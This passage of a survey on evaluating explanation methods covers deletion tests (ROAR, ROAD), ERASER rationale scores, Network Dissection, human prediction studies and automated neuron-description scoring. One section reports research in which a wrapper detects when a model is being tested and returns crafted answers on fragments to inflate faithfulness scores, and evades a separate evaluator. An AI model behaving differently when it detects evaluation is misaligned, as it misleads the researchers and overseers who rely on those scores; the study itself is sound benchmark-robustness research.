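Retraining also creates a problem, because the new network can learn from where pixels were deleted. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good saliency map marks the object, so the deletion leaves a hole on the object's side, and the new network can get the answer by locating the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

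Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this happens on ordinary images. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and trained a network only on masks, which show where the deleted pixels were and nothing of what the picture contained. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. They described the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

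$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

Here $x'$ is the modified image, $C$ its class and $M$ the mask. The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. ROAR is supposed to measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term can cancel the second, but it shrinks to zero if the modified image shows exactly which pixels are missing, as it nearly always does with a single fill colour.

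Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes hard to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for those directly beside, above and below it and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. If some neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise. The filled images are close enough to natural ones that retraining hardly changes the rankings. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the researchers removed the most important pixels first, and 0.94 when they removed the least important first. ROAD therefore skips retraining, and scoring one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

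The new filling also made the test more consistent. If a map is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most important pixels are removed first, and slowly when the least important are removed first. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the rankings of eight methods under these two orders had a correlation of −0.01, so a researcher could have reversed which of two methods ranked higher by changing the order of removal. With ROAD's filling the correlation was 0.61, or 0.58 without retraining. The new filling also changed the ranking of the four methods based on integrated gradients when the most important pixels were removed first. Plain SmoothGrad went from worst to best, and VarGrad dropped to last. This is close to the opposite of what Hooker and colleagues had found, although they used much larger images.

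### Blurred maps and random rectangles

Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered across the image. Song, Cha and Seo (2026) argue in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR favours compact masks whether or not they reflect anything about the network.

Their argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let $A$ be a saliency map for an image $X$, let $Z$ stand for the facts about the model that shaped the map, and let $\tilde{A}$ be the map after some alteration that uses neither the image nor the model, such as blurring. Then

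$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

The altered map contains no more information about the model than the original, so extra information cannot account for a better ROAR score.

An example with two-pixel images shows that such an improvement is possible. Each pixel is black or white at random, and the correct label is the colour of pixel 1. Suppose the model relies on pixel 2. A correct map gives pixel 2 the higher value, say (1, 2). ROAR then deletes pixel 2, but the retrained network can still get every label right from pixel 1, so the correct map gets the worst possible score. Suppose we then replace both values with their sum and subtract a little from the second, which gives (3, 2.9). The same operation also turns the map (2, 1) into (3, 2.9), so the result no longer depends on the model. ROAR now deletes pixel 1, the retrained network's accuracy falls to chance, and the uninformative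 map gets the best possible score.

To test whether this happens in practice, Song and colleagues altered real saliency maps by either applying a Gaussian blur or replacing each value with the highest value nearby. Across three image collections, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the other alteration improved it in 74. ROAD was no less vulnerable, as its scores improved in 78 and 76 comparisons, respectively. Some of the differences were small. For the unaltered maps, a measure of mask patchiness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

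The inequality does not rule out the objection that a blurred map might be a better guide to which parts of an image the network uses, since blurring removes noise as well as information. In a simpler experiment that is harder to dispute, Song and colleagues deleted half of each picture in a set of bird photographs, either as random single pixels or as one random rectangle. Retrained networks scored 71.0% with the random pixels deleted and 28.2% with the rectangle deleted. At 90% removal, they scored 62.0% and 5.3%. Neither mask contains any information about a model. The random ranking that Hooker and colleagues used as a control deletes scattered pixels, so a method may beat it only because its masks are less scattered.

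Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing pixels at all. The test either deletes a pixel completely or leaves it intact, and accuracy falls only when the last useful pixel is gone, so two maps that rank the useful pixels in different orders can get the same score. Their version gradually shifts the whole image in the direction given by the attribution and uses an image-generating model to keep the result looking natural. They also point out that ROAD's method of filling in removed pixels depends on the properties of images, so it doesn't work for text.

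### Human rationales and ERASER

A rationale is the textual counterpart of a marked region, the words or sentences that support an answer. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) brought together seven datasets in which people had marked rationales, so that researchers could compare methods on the same material. The team hoped to repeat the success of GLUE, a shared set of language tasks that had encouraged rapid progress in language models. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and lengths in tokens, which are roughly words.

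| Dataset | Task | Average length | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide from a report of a clinical trial whether a treatment changed an outcome | 4,761 | Not measured |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from Wikipedia | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Decide whether a review is positive | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Check a claim against sources | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Judge answers that depend on several sentences | 303 | 0.73 |
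| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question using common sense | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 16 | 0.74 |

Overlap with these passages measures only plausibility. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that, for CoS-E, crowdworkers highlighted the words that justified the correct answer.

For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues used two deletion scores. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer $j$ for the text $x$, let $r$ be the rationale, and let $x \backslash r$ be the text without it:

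$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \backslash r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model loses confidence without it, and low sufficiency, meaning the model is nearly as confident with the rationale alone as with the full input.

In an invented example, a model gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an attribution method selects "acting is superb" as the rationale. Deleting those words leaves "The plot is thin but the" and lowers the probability to 0.20, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. With only "acting is superb" as input, the probability is 0.96, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.96 = −0.06. Both are very good scores. For the rationale "plot is", the probability might be 0.88 without those words and 0.50 with those words alone, so comprehensiveness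 would be 0.02 and sufficiency 0.40.

Many methods score every word instead of choosing a passage. DeYoung and colleagues tested these without retraining the model. They removed the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results, much as Samek and colleagues had done with squares.

In their first results, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, the weights with which a model combines the words it reads, with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered copies of the text. On movie reviews, attention scored higher on plausibility, measured by how well it matched the human passages (0.417 against 0.280, with 0.259 for random scores). LIME scored higher on faithfulness, measured by comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129, with 0.058 for random scores). They did not claim that these were the best possible metrics, and preferred the name "results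 board" to "leaderboard".

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied the deletion scores to the human passages, which often did poorly. Sometimes the annotator was at fault. In one abusive comment containing two insults, the annotator had marked only the first, and the model's confidence in its answer stayed the same when that insult was deleted. In other cases the score was misleading. A model for detecting personal attacks had learned to answer "no attack" by default, even for an empty text, so an empty rationale for a harmless comment had almost perfect sufficiency.

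The scores also depended heavily on the model. In five of six datasets, human rationales looked less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model tested, than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler. Carton and colleagues proposed rescaling each score by the difference between the model's confidence on the full text and on an empty text, and warned against comparing raw scores across models.

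### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this dependence on the model. They left the model and the attribution method unchanged but added a wrapper around the model that detects when someone is running the test.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency require the model to read three kinds of text: the original, the rationale alone, and the original without the rationale. The last two are easy to recognize, because one is a handful of disconnected words and the other has gaps. Hsia and colleagues trained a second language model as a detector to identify which kind of text it is given and, for the two kinds of fragment, which answer the rationale supports. With two possible answers, there are five cases.

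The wrapper passes an original text to the original model and returns that model's answer. It gives "positive" a probability of 1 if the text is a rationale for "positive", and 0 if the text has had such a rationale removed. Anyone who uses the model on ordinary reviews gets the same answers and explanations as before.

If the model's confidence in the original is $c$, perfect detection makes comprehensiveness $c - 0 = c$. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, which makes it $1 - c$. The two scores add up to 1, the highest total any model can reach. The table shows the results on the movie reviews, where each rationale was the top-ranked 10% of tokens.

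| Attribution method | Comprehensiveness, before and after | Sum of both scores, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

The model's F1 score on the reviews was 92.4 out of 100 in every row, with and without the wrapper. Random words with the wrapper scored twice as high as LIME without it. On BoolQ, LIME with the wrapper reached the maximum score of 1.00. On MultiRC and FEVER, however, the detector misclassified some originals as fragments, and the F1 score fell in most cases, by at most 1.5 points.

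The trick works because the scores depend on the model's behaviour on fragments, which can vary independently of its behaviour on whole texts. Training on complete reviews doesn't require any particular answer to "acting is superb" or to a review with words removed, so developers can choose those answers without affecting anything a user would see. The explanation is supposed to be about the whole review, but after the subtraction most of the score comes from the fragments. An ordinary model's behaviour on fragments is an accident of its training, so its scores are partly accidental even when no one has manipulated them.

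The exploit changes the model, so it would not help someone who enters a new attribution method in a contest where the organizers supply a fixed model. It does apply to ERASER, which is set up to compare models that come with their own rationales. Hsia and colleagues did not accuse anyone of having used the exploit.

An obvious fix is to judge rationales with a separate evaluator trained on texts with randomly hidden words, as Jethani and colleagues proposed in 2021 with EVAL-X. It was meant to catch rationales that merely encode an answer, such as those from a system that highlights a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". Hsia and colleagues evaded it by taking the model's predicted answer and highlighting the words in the review that were most typical of that answer in the training data. With ten highlighted words, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, less than ten points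 below the original model's 92.5%, so the encoding went undetected by the researchers' criterion. With 100 words, it was 92.4%. Someone with access to the evaluator needs only one word, chosen because the evaluator gives the desired answer when shown it.

This second attack is less damning, since words typical of positive reviews are real evidence that a review is positive. But the procedure uses only the model's final answer, so it would produce the same highlights for any model that gave that answer. The highlights may therefore justify the label without explaining how the model reached it.

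Hsia and colleagues concluded that neither set of metrics is fit to be a benchmark. They consider optimizing a score the whole purpose of a benchmark, but they contrasted these metrics with ImageNet, where lowering the error rate took real advances in computer vision.

### Toolkits, disagreement and present use

As these objections accumulated, programmers made the metrics easier to run. In *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023) surveyed 17 software toolkits containing 86 metrics and recommended Quantus to most developers of attribution methods. Quantus covers the widest range of explanation types and includes the region test of Samek and colleagues, ROAD and the parameter randomization test. OpenXAI focuses on tabular data, such as credit records. It perturbs the features that an attribution ranks as important or unimportant and measures how far the prediction moves,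 and it has a public leaderboard. It also supplies artificial data and simple models for which the correct attribution is known, and Park and colleagues used these to check GOAR.

Having the code did not make results comparable. Le and colleagues ran one metric, infidelity, in three toolkits and in its inventors' own version. It disturbs an input $x$ by a random amount $I$ and compares the change that the attribution $\Phi$ predicts with the actual change in the model's output $f$:

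$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(I^{T}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\right)^2\right]$$

For integrated gradients on a single handwritten digit, the original code gave a score of 1.21, while three toolkits gave 2.36 (InterpretDL), 5,735 (Captum) and 24,780 (Quantus). The toolkits perturb the image in different ways by default. All four implementations ranked the three tested attribution methods in the same order, so Le and colleagues advise comparing scores only within one toolkit and reporting its version and settings.

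Different metrics often rank attribution methods differently. Rong and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Tomsett and others that found "alarmingly low agreement" among deletion tests without retraining. The occlusion and randomization tests that Binder's group compared in 2022 also favoured different methods. A toolkit with dozens of metrics makes such conflicts easier to notice, but it also makes it easier for researchers to report only the metric on which their own method wins. Le and colleagues recommend using several metrics, but this helps only if the metrics have different weaknesses. ROAR and ROAD share a weakness, since blurring the attribution maps improves the scores on both.

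Researchers still use deletion scores. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) evaluates a new attribution method with insertion and deletion curves. Song and colleagues list studies that used ROAR as recently as 2025, and describe applications to text, graphs and time series as well as images. They advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone and suggest publishing a measure of each map's patchiness next to its score, so that readers can judge how much of a method's advantage might come from blur.

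## Network Dissection and experiments with human subjects

Researchers use deletion tests to judge explanations of a network's answers, but they need a different measure to study the individual units inside it. Before 2017 they mostly looked at the images that activated a unit most strongly and described what those images had in common, which was too slow for large networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the human observer with a formula applied to a collection of labelled images. This was the first widely used method for counting interpretable units.

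### Counting concept detectors

Network Dissection uses an image collection called Broden, which combines several older datasets and covers 1,197 concepts, including 11 colours and hundreds of objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have more than one. For example, a black pixel in a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

The method works on convolutional networks, which apply each unit to every part of an image. The result is a coarse grid of activations, the unit's activation map. Bau and colleagues ran a network on all the Broden images and found, for each unit $k$, the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarged each map to the size of the labelled image and kept the pixels above the threshold as the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$. They then compared the mask with $L_c(x)$, the region labelled as concept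 $c$:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This score, intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them, with both numbers added up over the images. Here is an invented case with three images and the concept "lamp":

| Image | Lamp pixels | Mask pixels | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
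| Bedroom | 800 | 500 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Office | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Beach with a white ball | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 1,400 | 900 | 300 | 2,000 |

The score is 300/2,000 = 0.15. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04, so this unit counts as a lamp detector, although it missed one lamp entirely and activated on a ball. The cut-off is lenient, because a mask and a labelled region of the same size need to share only about 8% of their area to reach it. A layer's interpretability is the number of different concepts its units detect, so ten lamp detectors add only one to the count.

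To check the labels, the researchers showed crowdworkers 15 image patches that strongly activated a unit and asked whether the label described most of them. The units came from AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognize places. Workers accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. For descriptions written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%. These percentages cover only the units that people had been able to interpret.

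### Layers, architectures and rotation

The kinds of concept that units responded to changed with depth. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, gives counts for the AlexNet units that people could interpret. In the first layer, 36 of 57 responded to colours and 2 to objects. In the fifth layer, 12 of 194 responded to colours and 114 to objects.

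Among architectures, ResNet had the most detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognize places had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognizing a kitchen involves recognizing several objects. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, slightly raised AlexNet's accuracy but greatly reduced the number of detectors.

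The most informative experiment was about whether single units are worth studying at all. Szegedy and others had reported in 2013 that random combinations of units looked just as meaningful as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation $Q$ to the 256 activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of all the old ones. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output and $g$ is the rest of the network, then

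$$g(Q^{T}Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$$

so a network that undoes the rotation gives exactly the same answers as before. But the rotated layer had 80% fewer detectors. The original units were therefore special, at least by this measure, and a network's accuracy does not determine how interpretable its units are. This comparison is also fairer than the ranking of architectures, since both sides have the same number of units and face the same list of concepts.

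Zhou and colleagues raised several objections to their own method. A unit that responds to the corner of a room is not counted, because Broden has no label for it. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools may score too low on "chair" to count. The method also misses concepts that several units represent jointly, and the count may favour large networks. When they tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, many more detectors appeared although accuracy hardly changed. VGG scored higher than ResNet on the share of units that detect distinct concepts.

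Changing the 0.04 cut-off altered the counts but not the order of the networks. Changing the activation threshold, however, altered some units' labels. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but with a looser threshold both matched the colour brown. This is partly because a mask covering 0.5% of all pixels cannot have an overlap score above $0.005/p$ with a concept that covers a larger share $p$. At this threshold, a colour that fills more than an eighth of the pixels cannot reach 0.04, however closely the unit follows it. The label therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of threshold, and it describes only the unit's strongest activations.

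### Predicting a model's output

A label can match a unit without helping anyone predict what the network will do. Experiments with people can test directly whether an explanation helps. In the forward simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested, people see an input and an explanation, then predict the model's output. But many explanations reveal the output that people are supposed to predict. LIME, for instance, displays an estimate of the model's probability for its answer.

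In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed tests that prevent such shortcuts. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions about the outputs of two kinds of model. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from tabular records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were wrong on half the test inputs, so participants could not succeed by giving the true answer.

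In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the answers to the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's answer to it, and predicted its answer to an edited version of the input, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

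| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: weights for the most important inputs | 0.99 | **11.25** | 5.70 | 5.25 |
| Anchor: a rule that nearly fixes the answer | 1.71 | 5.01 | 0.86 | 5.66 |
| Prototype: a similar known case | 3.68 | 1.68 | −2.64 | **9.53** |
| Decision boundary: edits that flip the answer | −1.93 | 5.27 | −0.92 | 2.48 |
| All four combined | 3.80 | 0.33 | −2.07 | 7.36 |

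Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result, so even these successes are tentative. The failures are also tentative, because the margins of error are about 8 to 13 points and a useful gain could have gone undetected.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve participants' predictions. Asking people whether they like an explanation may therefore be a poor way to judge whether it helps them.

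### Saliency maps in use

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment on saliency maps, with 1,150 participants recruited online. Each participant saw five training images with the model's answers, predicted its answers to seven new images, and repeated this twice with fresh images. Some participants saw saliency maps during training, but nobody saw them during the tests. The researchers scored a method by dividing the accuracy of people who had trained with its maps by the accuracy of people who had trained without any. (Barez and colleagues list a similar measure that subtracts the two accuracies.)

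The maps helped in two of three scenarios. In one, a model told huskies from wolves by the background. After the third round, people who had seen GradCAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. Over all three rounds, GradCAM scored 1.34. On a model that classified leaves, the best methods scored 1.13. But no method helped people predict when an ImageNet classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that a saliency map shows where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights both foxes' ears, the viewer still doesn't know which property of the ears matters.

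They also compared these results with deletion scores. The methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful in the two scenarios where maps helped. This undermines the assumption that a better deletion score makes a method more useful, but deletion scores may still measure faithfulness, since people may be unable to use a faithful map. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) likewise found that automatic metrics did not reflect what mattered to people.

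In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes, running 19 studies with 50 participants each. Given GradCAM maps for a bird classifier, participants believed 72.4% of its correct answers and 67.2% of its wrong ones. In another task, participants saw maps for four possible answers and had to choose the right one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, barely better than guessing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which vary greatly from person to person. That objection applies less to the four-way task, which measured how often participants chose the right answer.

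### Predicting which image activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) applied prediction tests to the units inside a network to evaluate feature visualization. This popular technique starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The images are often striking, but nobody had measured how much people learn about a unit from them.

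In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one unit of GoogLeNet and then chose which of two new photographs activated that unit strongly. With synthetic reference images, the ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time. As a simple baseline, the researchers also used ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit. With these, participants were right 92% of the time and answered faster. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and laypeople.

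The synthetic images might still have been better at showing which part of a photograph causes the activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by asking people to predict how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's activation. Participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic images and 60% with no images. They did about as well with simpler alternatives as with the synthetic images.

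### Have newer vision models become easier to interpret?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to compare nine models. There were reasons to expect progress. Larger networks have more units and so less need to make one unit represent several things, and models trained on more data make mistakes more like those of people. The researchers chose the models to separate several possible influences:

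| What varied | Models |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of building block | ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each trained on 1 million ImageNet images or 400 million web images |
| Resistance to adversarial changes in the input | ResNet-50, with and without training for it |

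The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit, nine from the opposite end of its activation range, and two new photographs, one from near each end of that range. The participant chose the photograph that belonged with the strongly activating images. For each model and type of reference image, 63 people did 40 trials each, which gave 30 answers per unit. A unit's interpretability score was the share of correct answers.

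With photographs as references, every model scored about 80%. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. None beat GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, did worse. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. With synthetic references, scores were lower and tended to fall as accuracy rose. The ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes did better with them than every other model except GoogLeNet, but photographs were still more helpful. (The researchers left out the two ViT models here because there was no accepted way of making synthetic images for them.)

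Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the photographs in those trials came from the extremes of a unit's activations, where the task is easiest. For two models, ResNet-50 and a version trained on the web images, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and to nearly 50% when they were synthetic images. Photographs from the 95th and 85th percentiles were harder still. The units that people understood best in the easy trials were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder trials, so a good score in the easy trials does not mean that someone understands what a unit does across its whole range.

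This result appears to conflict with the Network Dissection ranking, in which ResNet came well ahead of GoogLeNet. But the two studies used different versions of ResNet and measured different things. Network Dissection counted the distinct concepts in a layer, and a larger layer can have more of them even if its typical unit is no clearer. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over randomly chosen units, so larger layers had no such advantage.

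The 2023 study is good evidence that units had not become easier to interpret as vision models improved. It was designed to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones. It also relied on the assumption that features correspond to single units. If newer models spread each feature over many units, participants would perform badly even if the features were orderly, a possibility that later motivated work on sparse autoencoders. A better method of explanation might also reveal a difference that reference images do not. Zimmermann and colleagues accept this in principle, but point out that they used the two most common methods.

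### The cost of asking people, and a substitute

The experiment cost around $12,000, mostly in payments to crowdworkers. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would have required more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Smaller studies are cheap. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method in one scenario costs $50, and one of the HIVE studies cost $70. Kim and colleagues say the real obstacles are the time and expertise needed to design a study.

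Noise was a further problem. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 133,310 answers but used only 76,000. They discarded those of workers who failed obvious questions, rushed, took very long breaks or had already taken part. Even careful workers give an imprecise score for any one unit. If the true score is 0.8, the standard error from 30 independent answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.07$$

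so the measured score could easily be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.95. An average over 84 units is much more precise, but someone who wants to know which units to trust needs many more answers.

Zimmermann and colleagues released all the answers as a dataset, hoping that others would learn to predict them automatically. The first two measures they tried, how rarely a unit was active and how concentrated its activation was within the image, did not predict its score. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, succeeded by keeping the task and replacing the human participant with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. A unit scores well if the strongly activating photograph resembles the strongly activating references more than the other photograph does.

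An interactive supplement, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, shows that this score reproduces the ranking of models from the human experiment. The researchers also ran a new experiment to check that high-scoring units were easier for people than low-scoring ones. They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models and found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. The comparison of nine models had given only weak evidence of this trend.

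Their paper opens with the remark that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize", but a measure that can be optimized is also subject to Goodhart's law. A developer could train a network so that the images at the top of each unit's range look alike. This would raise the score, but people might understand the rest of the range no better. The score is therefore safer for comparing networks that were not trained to raise it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers other automatic measures of how clear a unit's theme is and how many themes it has, and checks them against user studies.

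Researchers have also automated the prediction of model outputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model, in place of a human participant, to predict the first model's answers from inputs and explanations. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can make predictions without using the explanation. When they do, a correct prediction is no evidence that the explanation was good.

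## Automated scores for descriptions of neurons and features

Zimmermann and colleagues' automatic score measures how clear a unit is without describing it. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 in 2023 to describe units in language models and to test those descriptions.

### Simulating a neuron

The neurons belonged to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's researchers ran 60,000 random excerpts from its training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations and wrote a short description of what activated it. For the test, GPT-4 read the description and ten excerpts without the activations, and guessed how strongly the neuron would activate at each token. If $a_i$ is the true activation at token $i$ and $s_i$ is the guess, the score is their correlation:

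$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

Bars mark averages. A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Here is an invented neuron on a text of five tokens, with guesses from two possible descriptions:

| | Paris | was | quiet | in | August | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
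| True activation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | |
| Guess from "names of cities" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Guess from "capitalized words" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.92 |

The true activations average 3, so they differ from their average by 7, −3, −3, −3 and 2. The first set of guesses averages 2 and differs from it by 8, −2, −2, −2 and −2. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 56 + 6 + 6 + 6 − 4 = 70. The squared differences add up to 80 in both rows, so the score is 70/80 = 0.875.

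"Names of cities" gets this high score even though it completely misses the activation on "August". Most neurons activate strongly on only a few tokens, so a description that covers those tokens can still score high while missing much of the neuron's other activity. OpenAI said a score of 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a narrower claim than saying the description is correct.

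OpenAI released the descriptions and scores for every neuron. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, or when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its first description. Scores were lower for neurons from larger models. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4.

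A low score may mean that the neuron has no short description, that GPT-4 missed a good one, or that GPT-4 found a good one but used it badly to simulate the neuron. Much of the later argument about neurons is about which of these explains the low scores.

### High scores for wrong descriptions

The choice of excerpts made high scores easier to get. Five of the ten excerpts were among those that activated the neuron most, and the other five were random. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores with only random excerpts, for both neurons and sparse autoencoder latents.

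Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed how a description that is half wrong can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as activating on "2000" and "2001". The simulator makes a mistake only if "2001" turns up in one of the excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that any of the five random ones does is

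$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

so the error would go unnoticed 99.5% of the time.

They therefore tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 on sentences chosen to expose such errors. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. On average, the neuron activated on 64% of them. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and only 50% of it fitted the description. A neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence, but did activate in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, descriptions with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), although a relationship would be hard to detect among scores that range only from 0.8 to 1.

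The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero. Many descriptions were also too vague to test reliably. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers lasagne.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the neurons as the descriptions suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If the model uses a neuron to represent the year, overwriting that neuron's activation with the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They overwrote groups of neurons in tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, overwriting the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions picked out had about as much effect as overwriting random ones. Overwriting neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much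 larger effect. The model therefore did have neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them. Overwriting a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour in any task they tried.

### The interpretability illusion

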